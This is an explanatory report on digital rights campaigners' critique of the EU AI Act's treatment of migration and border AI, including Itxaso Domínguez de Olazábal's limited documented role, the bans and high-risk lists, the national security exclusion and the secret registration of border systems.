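# Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal's critique of the EU AI Act on migration and borders

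## The author, the law and the two positions

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. It bans a few uses of AI, sets requirements for a longer list of risky ones and leaves most others unregulated. Digital rights and migrant rights groups argue that the Act amounts to a two-tier regime, with weaker rules for migration, policing and security than for most other uses of AI. They say it protects people on the move (migrants, refugees, asylum seekers and people without regular status) less well than everyone else.

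Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal is a policy adviser at European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organisations that has coordinated much of this campaign. Her own role in the campaign is harder to identify than its argument.

### Domínguez de Olazábal's career and writings

She previously worked at 7amleh, the Arab Center for the Advancement of Social Media, a non-profit that documents how companies and governments violate Palestinians' digital rights. Her Tech Policy Press author page, *Itxaso Domínguez De Olazábal*, gives her title at 7amleh as EU Advocacy Officer. She has also held posts at the European Parliament and the EU Delegation to Egypt. A profile from the European Data Protection Supervisor, *Itxaso Dominguez*, says that at EDRi she works on privacy, data protection, corporate and state surveillance, and the role of security forces in content moderation. The speaker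 page for a May 2025 conference, *Itxaso Domínguez*, adds that she has a doctorate, teaches international relations and geopolitics, and researches tech colonialism, racial capitalism and securitisation, the process by which politicians turn an issue such as migration into a security matter.

Most of her work at EDRi concerns personal data. EDRi's two author pages for her, *Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal* and *Itxaso Domínguez*, list pieces on weak enforcement of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), data transfers to the United States, the EU's rules against terrorist content online, and trade deals that could block oversight of software. One of them, *When data never dies*, argues that lax enforcement of the GDPR does most harm to people who are already vulnerable. That argument is similar to her criticism of the AI Act but concerns a different law. The conference programme connects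 her more closely to the AI Act. It lists her in a session on fundamental rights impact assessments, the written accounts of possible harm that the Act requires from some users of high-risk AI, but does not include any remarks.

The public record of Domínguez de Olazábal's view on the AI Act and migration consists of one credit as an interviewee and her work for organisations that campaign on the subject. No signed article, talk or quoted statement by her on it has been found in English or Spanish. The two-tier argument can therefore be attributed only to EDRi and its allies. She probably accepts it, but this is inferred only from her work as an EDRi policy adviser.

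Afef Abrougui based the 2024 7amleh position paper *The European Union's AI Act and its Implications for Palestinian Digital Rights* mainly on desk research and legal analysis, then interviewed two experts to "consolidate" the findings and recommendations: Domínguez de Olazábal, who was at EDRi by then, and Meredith Veit of the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. The paper doesn't attribute any sentence to either of them.

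Abrougui argues that the Act permits a range of border technologies that civil society groups wanted banned, and that new EU laws on asylum and on the Schengen area's borders will increase demand for them. These technologies include lie detectors, dialect recognition to check where an asylum applicant comes from, and automated assessments of the risk a traveller poses. Migration authorities also do not have to describe their systems in the public part of the EU's register. Abrougui concludes that existing bias against Palestinians will influence automated decisions about them. Nearly 11,600 Palestinians applied for asylum in the EU in 2023, two-thirds more than in 2022.

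It is impossible to tell how much of this is Domínguez de Olazábal's. The migration chapter's footnotes cite the EU's asylum agency and the Platform for International Cooperation on Undocumented Migrants (PICUM), one of EDRi's campaign partners. Her influence is easier to see in the paper's first finding, that European companies can sell AI to Israel without the Act's safeguards. In April 2024 she published her own study for 7amleh on how the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, affects Palestinians outside the EU. Abrougui presents the AI Act paper as a successor to that study, and the first finding is also about effects abroad.

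### How the Act sorts AI systems

The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Yovan (2025), in *El Reglamento de Inteligencia Artificial de la Unión Europea y su impacto*, identifies four tiers: prohibited practices, high-risk systems, limited-risk systems and minimal-risk systems.

Article 5 prohibits practices including subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of a person's age, disability or social situation, social scoring, and the scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases. Some bans are partial. Live remote biometric identification compares the faces or other bodily features of passers-by with a database. Police may still use it in public places to search for missing persons and victims of certain crimes, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in serious crimes. Di Gianni,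 in *AI ACT, pratiche vietate e controlli alle frontiere esterne dell'Unione europea*, points out that Article 5 also applies to border control, with exceptions. Each ban's effect at the border therefore depends heavily on its wording. For example, the ban on emotion recognition covers workplaces and educational institutions, so it does not apply to a lie detector at a border post.

High-risk systems are legal but come with conditions. Annex III lists the areas in question, among them education, employment, public benefits, policing and the courts. Point 7 of the annex deals with migration, asylum and border control. It covers:

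- lie detectors and similar tools;
- systems that assess whether a person entering the EU poses a security, health or irregular-migration risk;
- systems that help officials examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits;
- systems that detect or identify people in the course of border and migration control, other than by checking travel documents.

The duties fall on the provider, which develops an AI system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. If a software company sells a foreign ministry a tool that scores visa applications, the company is the provider and the ministry is the deployer. The company has to manage the tool's risks throughout its life, look after the quality of its data, write technical documentation and instructions, and design the tool so that people can oversee it. The ministry has to assign that oversight to staff with the training and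 authority to carry it out, and report serious incidents. As a public body, it must also complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using the tool, naming the groups it is likely to affect and the harms they may suffer.

The provider is also the first to judge which tier a system belongs to. Yovan notes that a provider may conclude that a system in one of the Annex III areas is not high-risk, as long as it documents its reasoning and registers the system. Yovan thinks migration systems should need an outside assessment instead.

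Below the high-risk tier, the Act imposes only transparency requirements on limited-risk systems, such as telling people that they are dealing with a machine, and none on minimal-risk systems. A border system covered by neither Article 5 nor Annex III can therefore have hardly any obligations under the Act, which is why so much of the lobbying was about what went on those two lists.

### From proposal to law

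In 2020, before there was a text to amend, EDRi began to coordinate a broad civil society coalition on the coming law. In the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with #ProtectNotSurveil coalition*, four organisers describe how a working group on migration grew out of it. Guided by *Technological Testing Grounds*, a study by the researcher Petra Molnar, the group gathered cases of harm from AI in European migration control and drafted joint amendments. The EU put €341 million into research on AI for borders between 2007 and 2022, according to a count by the monitoring group Statewatch (2024), reported in the newspaper *El Periódico*.

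Caterina Rodelli of Access Now, another digital rights organisation, recalls that the group still worked through ad hoc meetings at the end of 2021. She says it became more organised partly because EU policymakers and even some digital rights colleagues maintained that migration "is not a digital rights issue". Chloé Berthélémy was EDRi's member of the core group at the time of the interview. Domínguez de Olazábal does not appear in this account of the coalition's origin.

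The Commission's proposal of April 2021 already placed several uses of AI in migration in the high-risk tier. A brief by the German Marshall Fund (2022), a think tank, explained that because decisions on immigration and refugee claims are opaque and leave officials wide discretion, automating them affects the rights to seek asylum and to privacy, as well as procedural rights such as an impartial decision-maker and an appeal.

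The campaigners wanted more than the Commission had offered. In their joint statement of December 2022, published by EDRi (2022), they asked for outright bans, a longer high-risk list, and coverage of the EU's own large migration databases. They argued, for instance, that migration forecasting software belonged on the high-risk list. Such forecasts influence where governments send staff and money, and a wrong one can leave a country unprepared and people without access to protection. The #ProtectNotSurveil website went live on 9 February 2023, according to the press release *EU Negotiations On AI Systems Must #ProtectNotSurveil People On The Move* in Scoop. That April, shortly before a vote in the Parliament, Chander and Smith (2023) made the case to a general audience on behalf of EDRi and PICUM in *As AI Act vote nears, the EU needs to draw a red line*.

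The Parliament settled its negotiating position in June 2023. Alyna Smith of PICUM says that it reflected a large number of the coalition's demands. Several of those demands were dropped in the trilogue, the closed negotiations in which Parliament, Council and Commission agree on a final text, which ended in a political deal on 8 December 2023. Smith calls the final text "a disappointment in many ways". A campaigner who had worked on the Act for years wrote in Just Security that it fell short on protecting the most vulnerable.

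The Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024 and the Council followed in May. The Regulation is dated 13 June 2024, entered into force that August and took effect in stages after that. The coalition continued its work, and Amnesty International (2025) based a guide to technology in migration and asylum on the coalition's recommendations. The text of the law may still change, because on 19 November 2025 the Commission presented its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws that includes the AI Act. Fathallah (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act and the violent logics of border AI* that campaigners expect the package to weaken protections they already considered inadequate.

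### The two positions

The critics say that the Act creates a separate, weaker regime for people on the move. The coalition's statement on the day of the Parliament's vote, EDRi's *#ProtectNotSurveil* (2024), allows that the Act may do some good in other areas, but objects that lawmakers refused to ban the systems it considers most harmful at borders, such as discriminatory risk assessments and forecasts that help authorities push people back. EDRi and its partners add that the high-risk list omits many other migration systems, which are therefore not subject to its duties. The critics also object that migration authorities may register their high-risk systems out of public view, and that the Act does not cover AI that a state uses exclusively for national security. Rodelli calls the result a "totally separate legal framework" and blames a double standard in EU law, which protects personal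 data strictly under the GDPR but lets authorities pool migrants' data across linked databases. Legal scholars, including Yovan, have reached related conclusions, and Verfassungsblog's *EU's AI Act and Migration Control* (2024) also finds shortcomings in how the Act safeguards fundamental rights. Rodelli goes further, saying that the authorities may use even prohibited systems "indiscriminately". That seems too strong, since Article 5 has no general exemption for migration authorities and the high-risk duties do bind them, but the narrower objections do not depend on it.

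The legislators' case is that the Act puts binding duties on border AI for the first time while leaving states able to control their borders. Recital 60, the part of the preamble that explains the migration entries in Annex III, states that people in these procedures are often vulnerable and depend on what the authorities decide, which the critics would accept. It places the systems in the high-risk tier because they therefore need to be accurate, non-discriminatory and transparent. It adds that states should never use AI to get around the 1951 Refugee Convention or the rule against returning people to danger. Recital 63 is relevant to the charge that the Act "enables" harmful systems, because it states that high-risk status does not make a system lawful if other EU or national law forbids it. Border authorities already had to respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and data protection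 law, and the Act adds requirements for the software itself. *Predecir la migración*, a Spanish conference paper that is mostly critical of border AI, regards such requirements as crucial where an error can mean an unjust refusal of asylum. It also cites the legal scholar Ana Beduschi's argument that states may have a positive obligation to use available technology to identify and assist vulnerable migrants, which counts against sweeping bans. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states. The legislators' case is weakened by the fact that recitals guide the interpretation of a law without creating duties of their own, so the assurance about refugees depends on the Act's articles for its legal force.

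## Whether border AI should have been banned or classed as high-risk

Campaigners wanted the EU to ban four kinds of border AI rather than allow them under the rules for high-risk systems. The final Act classes three of them mainly as high-risk. It neither bans the fourth, forecasting migration movements, nor classes it as high-risk.

### What the Act bans, regulates and leaves alone

Article 5 now contains nine bans, according to *AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law. Some apply at borders as they do anywhere else. One of these forbids biometric categorisation to deduce certain protected characteristics, such as religion or sexual orientation, from a person's face or body. An asylum office therefore may not use software to guess these characteristics from an applicant's face, even though asylum claims often depend on them.

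The bans that campaigners cared about most are narrower. The ban on live remote biometric identification covers police use in publicly accessible spaces, and a recital reproduced by Digital Policy Alert excludes border control from those spaces. The ban on crime prediction covers only predictions of criminal offences based solely on profiling or personality traits. It will usually not cover a tool that predicts whether a visitor will overstay a visa.

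The high-risk systems are listed in the four entries in point 7 of Annex III, which range from lie detectors to systems that identify people. The European Commission interprets these entries in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) and gives the border examples in *Migration, asylum and border control management*. Live facial recognition at a crossing point is high-risk, as are drones and surveillance towers that spot people so that a patrol can intercept them. Software that analyses an asylum applicant's speech to suggest a country of origin is also high-risk, and the EU's asylum agency is developing a tool of this kind, according to Statewatch's *Cop out*.

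The remaining systems have no high-risk duties. According to the Commission, these include software that forecasts migration flows from aggregate data, cameras that estimate the length of a queue, and systems that look for people in distress at sea solely to rescue them. The high-risk entry on identifying people also exempts checks of travel documents, but a forgery detector becomes high-risk when officials use it to decide on a visa or an asylum claim.

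Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on whether its output concerns a particular person. A system that calculates overstay rates by route and season is outside point 7. If the authorities apply those rates to named travellers and pull some aside, the whole arrangement is high-risk, even if ordinary rule-based software does the second step, which closes an obvious loophole. The treatment of phones is more lenient. Software that analyses an applicant's phone to test their account of the journey is high-risk, but the Commission thinks a tool that only extracts all the location data, without prioritising any of it, could count as preparatory work and be exempt from the high-risk duties, even though the applicant's phone is searched in both cases.

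Whether emotion recognition is banned or classed as high-risk can depend on who uses it and on whom. Suppose that an airport company buys software that reads stress and anger from people's faces. The company breaks the law if it uses the software on its baggage handlers to see who is losing patience. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, a law firm's copy of the text, lists only medical and safety reasons as exceptions to this workplace ban, which also covers border guards as employees. If border police at the same airport use the software on arriving passengers to help judge whether they are lying, it is a high-risk system under point 7. The police may use it, provided that other law allows it and that they and the provider meet their duties.

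The lawmakers' own reasons for the workplace ban make this difference hard to justify. Recital 44 cites doubts about the science, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and the imbalance of power between employers and workers. Travellers come from many cultures and, as Recital 60 acknowledges, depend on what the authorities decide.

### What campaigners asked for and what the trilogue left

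About 190 organisations signed the joint statement of December 2022, which is also available from Privacy International as *The EU AI Act must protect people on the move*. The table compares the statement's demands with Parliament's position of 14 June 2023 and the final Act.

| Use of AI | Joint statement, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion recognition and lie detectors | Ban | Ban on emotion recognition, including at borders | High-risk at borders; ban only at work and in education |
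| Risk assessment of individuals | Ban | High-risk | High-risk |
| Forecasting of migration | Ban if used to stop people; otherwise high-risk | High-risk | On neither list |
| Remote biometric identification | Ban at borders and around detention facilities | Ban on live use in all publicly accessible places | Police ban with exceptions, not covering border control; high-risk at borders |

Parliament accepted the campaigners' demand on emotion recognition in full. Its ban on live biometric identification had no exceptions for the police, but it was not the specific ban for borders and detention facilities that they had proposed. Parliament also added two entries to the high-risk list: forecasting, and surveillance systems that detect or identify people at borders.

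It did not adopt the other two bans. Individual risk assessment stayed in the high-risk tier, where the Commission had put it in 2021. Forecasting became high-risk whatever its purpose, including when a government uses it to keep people from reaching the EU.

In the trilogue, negotiators then removed much of what the campaigners had won. They dropped the references to borders and policing from the emotion recognition ban, took forecasting out of Annex III, and gave the police their exceptions for live identification. They kept Parliament's entry on border surveillance, with the exception for travel documents.

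*A dangerous precedent*, the #ProtectNotSurveil coalition's statement after the final vote in March 2024, blames the Act's exemptions on pressure from member states, police and the security industry. That pressure may well explain what the trilogue removed, but it can't fully explain the missing bans. Parliament's negotiators never had a mandate to ban individual risk assessment or forecasting, so two of the four bans would have been missing even if they had won every point.

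The coalition also overstates its case in places. It says that the prohibitions do not extend to migration, which is true of emotion recognition but not of biometric categorisation. It also says that the high-risk list excludes biometric identification systems and fingerprint scanners. But point 7 of that list covers AI that identifies people during migration control, and a mobile fingerprint scanner that uses AI to search a migration database seems to qualify. The coalition is right that the list excludes forecasting tools, and that AI in the EU's large migration databases need not comply with the Act until 2030. eu-LISA (2024), the agency that runs the databases, gives the deadline as 31 December of that year.

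### Whether procedure can repair the harm

In the Privacy International copy of the joint statement, the campaigners justify bans by arguing that some risks "will never be fixed by technical means or procedural safeguards". Their reasons for this claim vary by system.

The campaigners regard lie detectors as pseudo-science, so no amount of testing or documentation would make the results meaningful. They object to risk assessments because these judge people on factors outside their control, or on inferences from personal characteristics. The problem with forecasting is its purpose. A more accurate forecast would be more useful to a government that wants to stop people before they can claim asylum, so high-risk duties on testing and data quality could make the tool more harmful. This seems to be the best argument for a ban, since it would hold even if the technology worked perfectly. But a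 reception centre can use the same forecast to decide how many beds to prepare, which is why the campaigners asked for a ban on one use of forecasting and high-risk status for the rest. That distinction would be awkward to enforce because it depends on what a ministry wanted the forecast for.

Access Now's *The EU AI Act* gives iBorderCtrl as its example of a border lie detector. The EU funded this research project from 2016 to 2019 through its Horizon 2020 research programme, and the project ran pilots with partners in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. Before the trip, travellers answered questions from an animated border guard through a webcam. Software analysed their answers and small facial movements to estimate whether they intended to deceive, and an officer at the border could then see the result.

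The developers reported that the lie detector was right about three-quarters of the time in an early test with 32 volunteers, some of whom they had asked to lie. The sample was small, and the volunteers had much less to fear than someone whose entry depends on the interview. In 2019 a reporter for *The Intercept* tried the system at the Serbian-Hungarian border and answered honestly, but it classed four of the 16 answers as false.

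Most travellers are honest, so lie-detection software that is right three-quarters of the time can still flag far more honest people than liars. Suppose that 100 in every 10,000 travellers lie, and that the software is right 75% of the time about liars and honest people alike. It would catch 75 liars and miss 25. It would also flag 2,475 of the 9,900 honest travellers, so about 97 of every 100 people flagged would be honest. The rate of one liar in 100 is only illustrative, but even at one in ten, three-quarters of the people flagged would be honest.

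High-risk duties would help with some of this, because the provider would have to test the system and state its accuracy in the instructions, and a ministry could do the same calculation before buying. But Article 15 requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy and sets no minimum, so a ministry could decide that 75% was good enough for choosing whom to question further. Better data will also not create a dependable link between facial movements and lying if none exists. The critics' claim about procedure therefore looks right for lie detectors, or at least the Act contains nothing that would reliably keep a system like iBorderCtrl out of use.

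The court case gives them only limited support, because it concerned public access to research documents and predates the Act's duties. Patrick Breyer, a German member of the European Parliament, sued the EU's research agency for the project's documents, including its ethical and legal assessments. In December 2021 the EU's General Court ordered the agency to reconsider part of its refusal but let it withhold material whose release would harm the developers' commercial interests. Breyer appealed for the rest, and the Court of Justice dismissed the appeal in September 2023. Neither court ruled on whether border authorities may use lie detectors. The case does show that the people a safeguard is meant to protect may be unable to read all of it, as with the project's ethics reports. The Act's technical documentation has a similar limit because it goes to regulators.

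### The case for the high-risk tier

Legislators argue that high-risk duties stop bad systems without giving up useful ones. Some of the European Commission's examples support this. Sensors that detect people hidden in a lorry serve border control, but they can also save someone from suffocating. Software that spots forged passports protects honest applicants from suspicion. However, campaigners were not asking for a ban on either of these. They wanted border surveillance classed as high-risk, which it largely is. The legislators' argument still has to hold for the uses that campaigners did want banned.

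The case for classing border AI as high-risk instead of banning it is strongest for risk assessment. Border officers have to choose whom to question, with or without software. Their hunches are hard to test for bias, but a scoring system can be run on past cases to see whether it treats some groups worse. The case is weaker for lie detectors, because it is much harder to think of a useful one that a ban would have prevented.

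The Commission's draft guidelines give critics some support even on risk assessment. One example is a system that ranks visa applicants by how likely they are to overstay, using nationality and similar proxies, and sends certain groups for more intensive checks. The Commission treats it as high-risk. It would be banned only if it amounted to social scoring, meaning a general judgement of someone's behaviour over time and across different areas of life. A tool that infers from a traveller's recent online searches that they may intend to migrate irregularly is also high-risk, unless it also predicts crime in a way that Article 5 forbids. Access Now cites a similar real system, the UK Home Office's algorithm for sorting visa applications, which would be high-risk in the EU. The Home Office suspended it in 2020 amid complaints that it entrenched racism.

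Under Recital 63, classing a system as high-risk does not make its use legal. Annex III covers migration systems only "in so far as their use is permitted under relevant Union or national law" (Springlex, 2024). Discrimination law might rule out the nationality ranking, and the EU's Court of Justice has set limits on automated profiling of travellers. The Commission took the same line in its guidelines on banned practices, announced in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025). According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a system that Article 5 does not ban may, under those guidelines, still be unlawful under other laws such as the GDPR. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and they changed little for border authorities. Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* reported that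 the Act had left carve-outs for border control as well as for the police.

Timing is a further difficulty for the legislators. The original bans have applied since February 2025, but the EU postponed the duties for Annex III systems, which were due in August 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new date as 2 December 2027. Until then, nobody can say from experience whether the duties catch bad border systems.

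The postponement was part of the amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, which are now law as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The amendments also added the ninth ban, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. Legislators could have reconsidered lie detectors at borders while amending Article 5, but the European Commission's current list of banned practices still limits the emotion recognition ban to workplaces and education.

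### Exports of systems banned at home

Even a complete set of bans would have applied only inside the EU. The Act covers providers that place AI on the EU market or put it into service there, deployers based in the EU, and foreign companies whose systems produce results for use in the EU. A French company that sells emotion recognition software to a police force outside the EU falls into none of these groups, as long as nobody uses the results in the EU. It can therefore export a system that it could not sell to an employer in the EU.

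Abrougui's 2024 paper for 7amleh made this point about sales to Israel. 7amleh's *How EU Funding and Exports of High-risk AI Systems* (2026) develops it further, though Domínguez de Olazábal was not one of the two experts interviewed this time. The report draws on desk research on Egypt, Lebanon, Morocco, Palestine and Tunisia, and identifies three routes by which European technology reaches governments in the region: money for migration control, research and investment funds that go to Israeli companies, and ordinary commercial sales.

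Most of the products in the sales 7amleh documents would be legal in the EU, some of them as high-risk systems. In 2020 the French company Idemia agreed with an Egyptian military-owned manufacturer to make fingerprint, face and iris recognition devices. In 2025 another French company, Thales, agreed to modernise passenger control at Beirut airport with fingerprint recognition and new cameras. Several of the other contracts are older than the Act. The closest case to a banned use concerns TKH Group, a Dutch company. Amnesty International found its cameras in occupied East Jerusalem and thought they were probably part of an Israeli facial recognition network. With some exceptions, Article 5 bans EU police from scanning everyone on a street in real time. But TKH supplied cameras, which a rule against exporting banned AI might not have covered.

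The 7amleh report's evidence on migration funding is less direct. Roughly 10% of the EU's main fund for cooperation with non-EU countries is set aside for migration and forced displacement, and in 2023 and 2024 the EU made agreements with Egypt, Lebanon, Morocco and Tunisia that cover migration control. The EU has also paid for equipment in the region, including biometric systems, tools for screening travellers and automatic gates. Because the EU publishes little about what this equipment can do, 7amleh concludes only that some of it probably uses AI. Nashif (2026), who directs 7amleh, is less cautious in *Research reveals that EU AI rules stop at its borders*. He writes as if the agreements had led to the equipment transfers, although some of the report's sources are older than the agreements.

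EU lawmakers can reply that exports belong under the 2021 Dual-Use Regulation, which controls goods with both civilian and military uses and can require a licence for surveillance technology that may be used for internal repression. 7amleh considers this a poor substitute. The regulation defines surveillance items as those designed for covert monitoring through information and telecommunication systems, a definition that doesn't easily fit a visible airport gate. It doesn't define a "serious" human rights violation, so each government decides for itself, and adding a new technology to the controls requires all member states to agree. The EU's corporate due diligence law might have filled part of the gap, but in November 2025 Parliament voted to limit it to companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover. Nashif wants the AI Act itself to cover exports.

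Chris Jones, the director of Statewatch and one of 7amleh's interviewees, doubts that these systems spread only through sales. He describes a "security ideology transfer", in which the EU shows other states how it controls its borders and they then buy the technology themselves. If he is right, a ban on border lie detectors inside the EU would have had some influence abroad even without a rule on exports.

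## Exemptions for security and secrecy for migration authorities

The high-risk tier protects people only if its duties apply and someone can check that authorities meet them. The national security exclusion exempts some systems from the Act entirely. Other provisions keep police and migration systems under the Act but hide their registration, relax checks on biometric matches, or let authorities use AI without telling the people concerned.

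### The national security exclusion

Article 2(3) of the amended AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes AI used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion depends on the purpose of the use, not the type of user. Border police could therefore rely on it if they used a tool only to track a terrorist cell, but an intelligence service could not rely on it to find people who had overstayed their visas. Article 2(3) contains no procedure for claiming the exclusion, so an authority can treat a system as exempt without telling the Act's supervisors.

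The word "exclusively" matters most for products with several uses. The legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou (2024), in *The AI Act National Security Exception*, explains that a system must comply with the Act if it also serves law enforcement or public security. If a company sells the same face-matching software to an intelligence service and to border police, the company and the border police must meet the Act's requirements, even though the intelligence service's own use is exempt. Security agencies often depend on commercial suppliers, and Vogiatzoglou doubts that many suppliers would find it profitable to build a separate version for national security alone.

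Palantir's data analysis platform Gotham is a real product of this kind. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement spotlight* (2026), its users include French intelligence, German state police, Europol and Frontex, the EU's border agency. The think tank argues that the Act stops applying when these agencies invoke national security. Frontex would struggle to do so, because it would have to claim that a border agency uses Gotham exclusively for national security.

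Critics fear that governments will use the national security label anyway. A ministry could argue that any irregular arrival might be a terrorist and call its whole screening system a national security tool. Such a claim is easier to make because member states have no common definition of national security. Legislators reply that the Treaty on European Union leaves national security to the member states, so the EU had to stay out of it.

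The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with a similar argument in its *La Quadrature du Net* judgment of October 2020, which concerned national laws that made telecoms companies keep records of everyone's communications and locations. The Court held that the treaty's protection of national security covers only what states do themselves, and that EU law applies when they impose duties on companies in a field it regulates. According to the Court's *Press Release No 123/20* (2020), EU law forbids such blanket retention, though a state facing a serious threat to national security may depart from the rule.

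The judgment also defined threats to national security as activities that could seriously destabilise a country's fundamental structures or directly threaten its population, such as terrorism. The Court distinguished these from the general and permanent risk of disturbances or serious crime, which is a matter of public security. Routine border control would seem to fail this test, because visa overstays and irregular crossings happen all the time, and software that scores every applicant runs whether or not there is a particular threat. A search for known members of a terrorist group would probably pass. A government would find it harder to argue that a sudden mass arrival was a hostile neighbour's attempt to destabilise it, but the argument might still succeed.

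The judgment is less clear about whether the exclusion itself is lawful. Article 2(3) applies to private companies as well as public bodies, and Vogiatzoglou argues that this conflicts with the Court's case law, which ranks above the Act. But the Court was interpreting a privacy law that already covered telecoms companies. It did not say that EU legislators must regulate every company that works on national security. In *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability*, Prabu and Wisniak (2026) also treat it as an open question whether rulings on communications data extend to AI.

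So the treaty allowed legislators to exclude national security but probably did not require such a broad exclusion. Its breadth was a political choice, and the Centre for Future Generations reports that France led the push for it with support from Italy and Sweden. France has also resisted the Court's approach. After the *La Quadrature du Net* case returned to France, its highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, ruled that the EU standards had to be reviewed in light of France's own understanding of its security needs, according to the journal article *National Security Concerns as an Exception to EU Standards on Data Protection*. A definition from the Court of Justice may therefore not settle how each state uses the exclusion.

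A system excluded from the Act still has to comply with other law. EU data protection law can apply if the data came from companies or the police, and the European Convention on Human Rights has no general exclusion for national security. But neither replaces the Act's supervisors or its duties on testing and documentation.

### Evidence that states use the exclusion at borders

No documented case has been found of a government invoking the national security exclusion in Article 2(3) for migration control. *The AI Act isn't enough* (2025), a guest article for EDRi by its Slovenian affiliate Danes je nov dan, warns that the exclusion could enable discriminatory migration practices. Its example is a protest that the authorities put under AI surveillance by citing national security, and it gives no actual case from a border.

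Prabu and Wisniak, of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, looked at security claims over AI in four countries. Hungary had used facial recognition against people at Pride events but had not invoked the exclusion. Spain and Serbia, which is not in the EU, had refused to give access to welfare algorithms on national security grounds, in disputes that began before the Act took effect. The example closest to migration comes from France, where authorities have used risk assessments from Idemia since 2016 to flag air passengers by their routes and payment methods. Prabu and Wisniak do not report that France claimed the exclusion for this.

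The Good Lobby (2025), a campaign group, wrote that the Act's national security exceptions would let governments monitor refugees in border areas in real time. Governments do not need those exceptions to do this, because the ban on live biometric identification does not cover border control.

The lack of cases is only weak evidence that states will use the exclusion sparingly, because they would probably keep such uses secret. They also have little reason to claim an exemption from the high-risk duties before those duties start to apply in December 2027.

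### What the register leaves out

Providers normally have to enter a high-risk system in a public EU database before they sell it, and public authorities have to register their use of it. For policing, migration, asylum and border control, registrations go into a secure section instead. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 49*, only the Commission and certain national supervisory authorities, normally data protection authorities, can open this section. For EU bodies such as Frontex, the European Data Protection Supervisor takes the place of the national authorities. Registration is still compulsory, and a migration authority may not use a system that the provider has not registered.

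The secure section also holds less information. Suppose a welfare office and a foreign ministry each buy software that scores applicants. The table applies Article 49 to every entry in the European Commission's *Annex VIII*.

| Information in the register | Welfare software: public | Visa software: public | Visa software: supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider, product name and purpose | Yes | No | Yes |
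| Whether it is in use, and in which countries | Yes | No | Yes |
| Authority that uses it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Short description of its data and operating logic | Yes | No | No |
| Instructions for use | Yes | No | No |
| Provider's declaration that it complies | Yes | No | No |
| Summary of the fundamental rights impact assessment | Yes | No | No |
| Summary of any data protection impact assessment | Yes | No | No |

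A journalist could learn from the register that the welfare software uses applicants' address histories, and that the office had identified homeless people as a group the software might harm. The journalist could then ask what the office had done about that risk. The register would not even show that the visa software exists.

Supervisors can get some of the missing material in other ways. A deployer normally has to send them the results of its fundamental rights impact assessment, and the provider has to keep the technical documentation available to them for ten years. The omission matters more when a provider decides that its system is not high-risk. The provider normally has to register which of the Act's exemption conditions it relies on, but Article 49 drops this requirement for border systems. A supervisor could therefore see that a company had exempted its visa tool, but not why. Secrecy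 is a weak justification for this, since the supervisor already has access to the secure section.

The Act makes a similar exception for sandboxes, where developers test new AI under supervision. A sandbox project that reuses personal data normally has to publish a short summary of its aims and expected results. Police and migration projects are exempt, as noted on Verfassungsblog.

Some of this secrecy may result from police lobbying. Statewatch's *Automating Authority* quotes a document in which the European Clearing Board, an informal group set up by senior police officers, credits its lobbying with changes to the Council's position, including exceptions to the mandatory publication of police AI systems. The group has reason to exaggerate its influence, but the document shows that police forces wanted these exceptions.

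### Confirming a biometric match

Article 14(5) normally forbids the deployer of a remote biometric identification system to act on a match until two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

Verfassungsblog criticises the Act for not explaining when requiring two people to confirm a result would be disproportionate, or which interests lawmakers should weigh. It also describes this requirement as covering the output of every high-risk system, but it covers only biometric identification and never applied to visa scores.

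A second check can greatly reduce errors. If cameras at a port wrongly matched 100 travellers with people on a watchlist, an officer who noticed nine errors in ten would let ten wrong matches through. A second officer with the same accuracy, working independently, would reduce that to one. In practice the gain would be smaller, because both officers see the same similar faces and know that the software has suggested a match.

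The waiver could be very wide, because police and border authorities are the most obvious users of remote biometric identification. But it has to rest on a law, so an officer can't invoke it just to save time. The general duty of human oversight still applies. The software also has to log its matches and the people who verified them, and deployers normally keep the logs for at least six months. A supervisor could use the logs to investigate a disputed match.

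### Telling people that a system is in use

Article 50 requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. It also requires anyone who uses emotion recognition or biometric categorisation to tell the people exposed to it. Exceptions apply to systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crime, subject to safeguards.

These exceptions concern crime rather than migration itself. Border guards who use emotion recognition to judge whether a tourist is lying about a holiday have to tell the tourist. They may not have to tell people when they use the same software to detect people smugglers, if the law permits that use. Where irregular entry is itself a crime, a government could describe much of its border control as crime detection. In its article for EDRi, Danes je nov dan asks Slovenia not to pass laws that would let the authorities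 avoid Article 50 in this way.

A separate duty in Article 26(11) weakens the critics' argument that people cannot challenge a system they do not know exists. It requires deployers of the high-risk systems in Annex III to tell people when a system makes or helps make decisions about them. For police uses, the EU's 2016 directive on police data applies instead, and it lets states delay or withhold information. Migration authorities have no such exception for ordinary visa, asylum and residence decisions. The foreign ministry in the example would therefore have to tell applicants that software helped assess them, even though it may keep its register entry secret.

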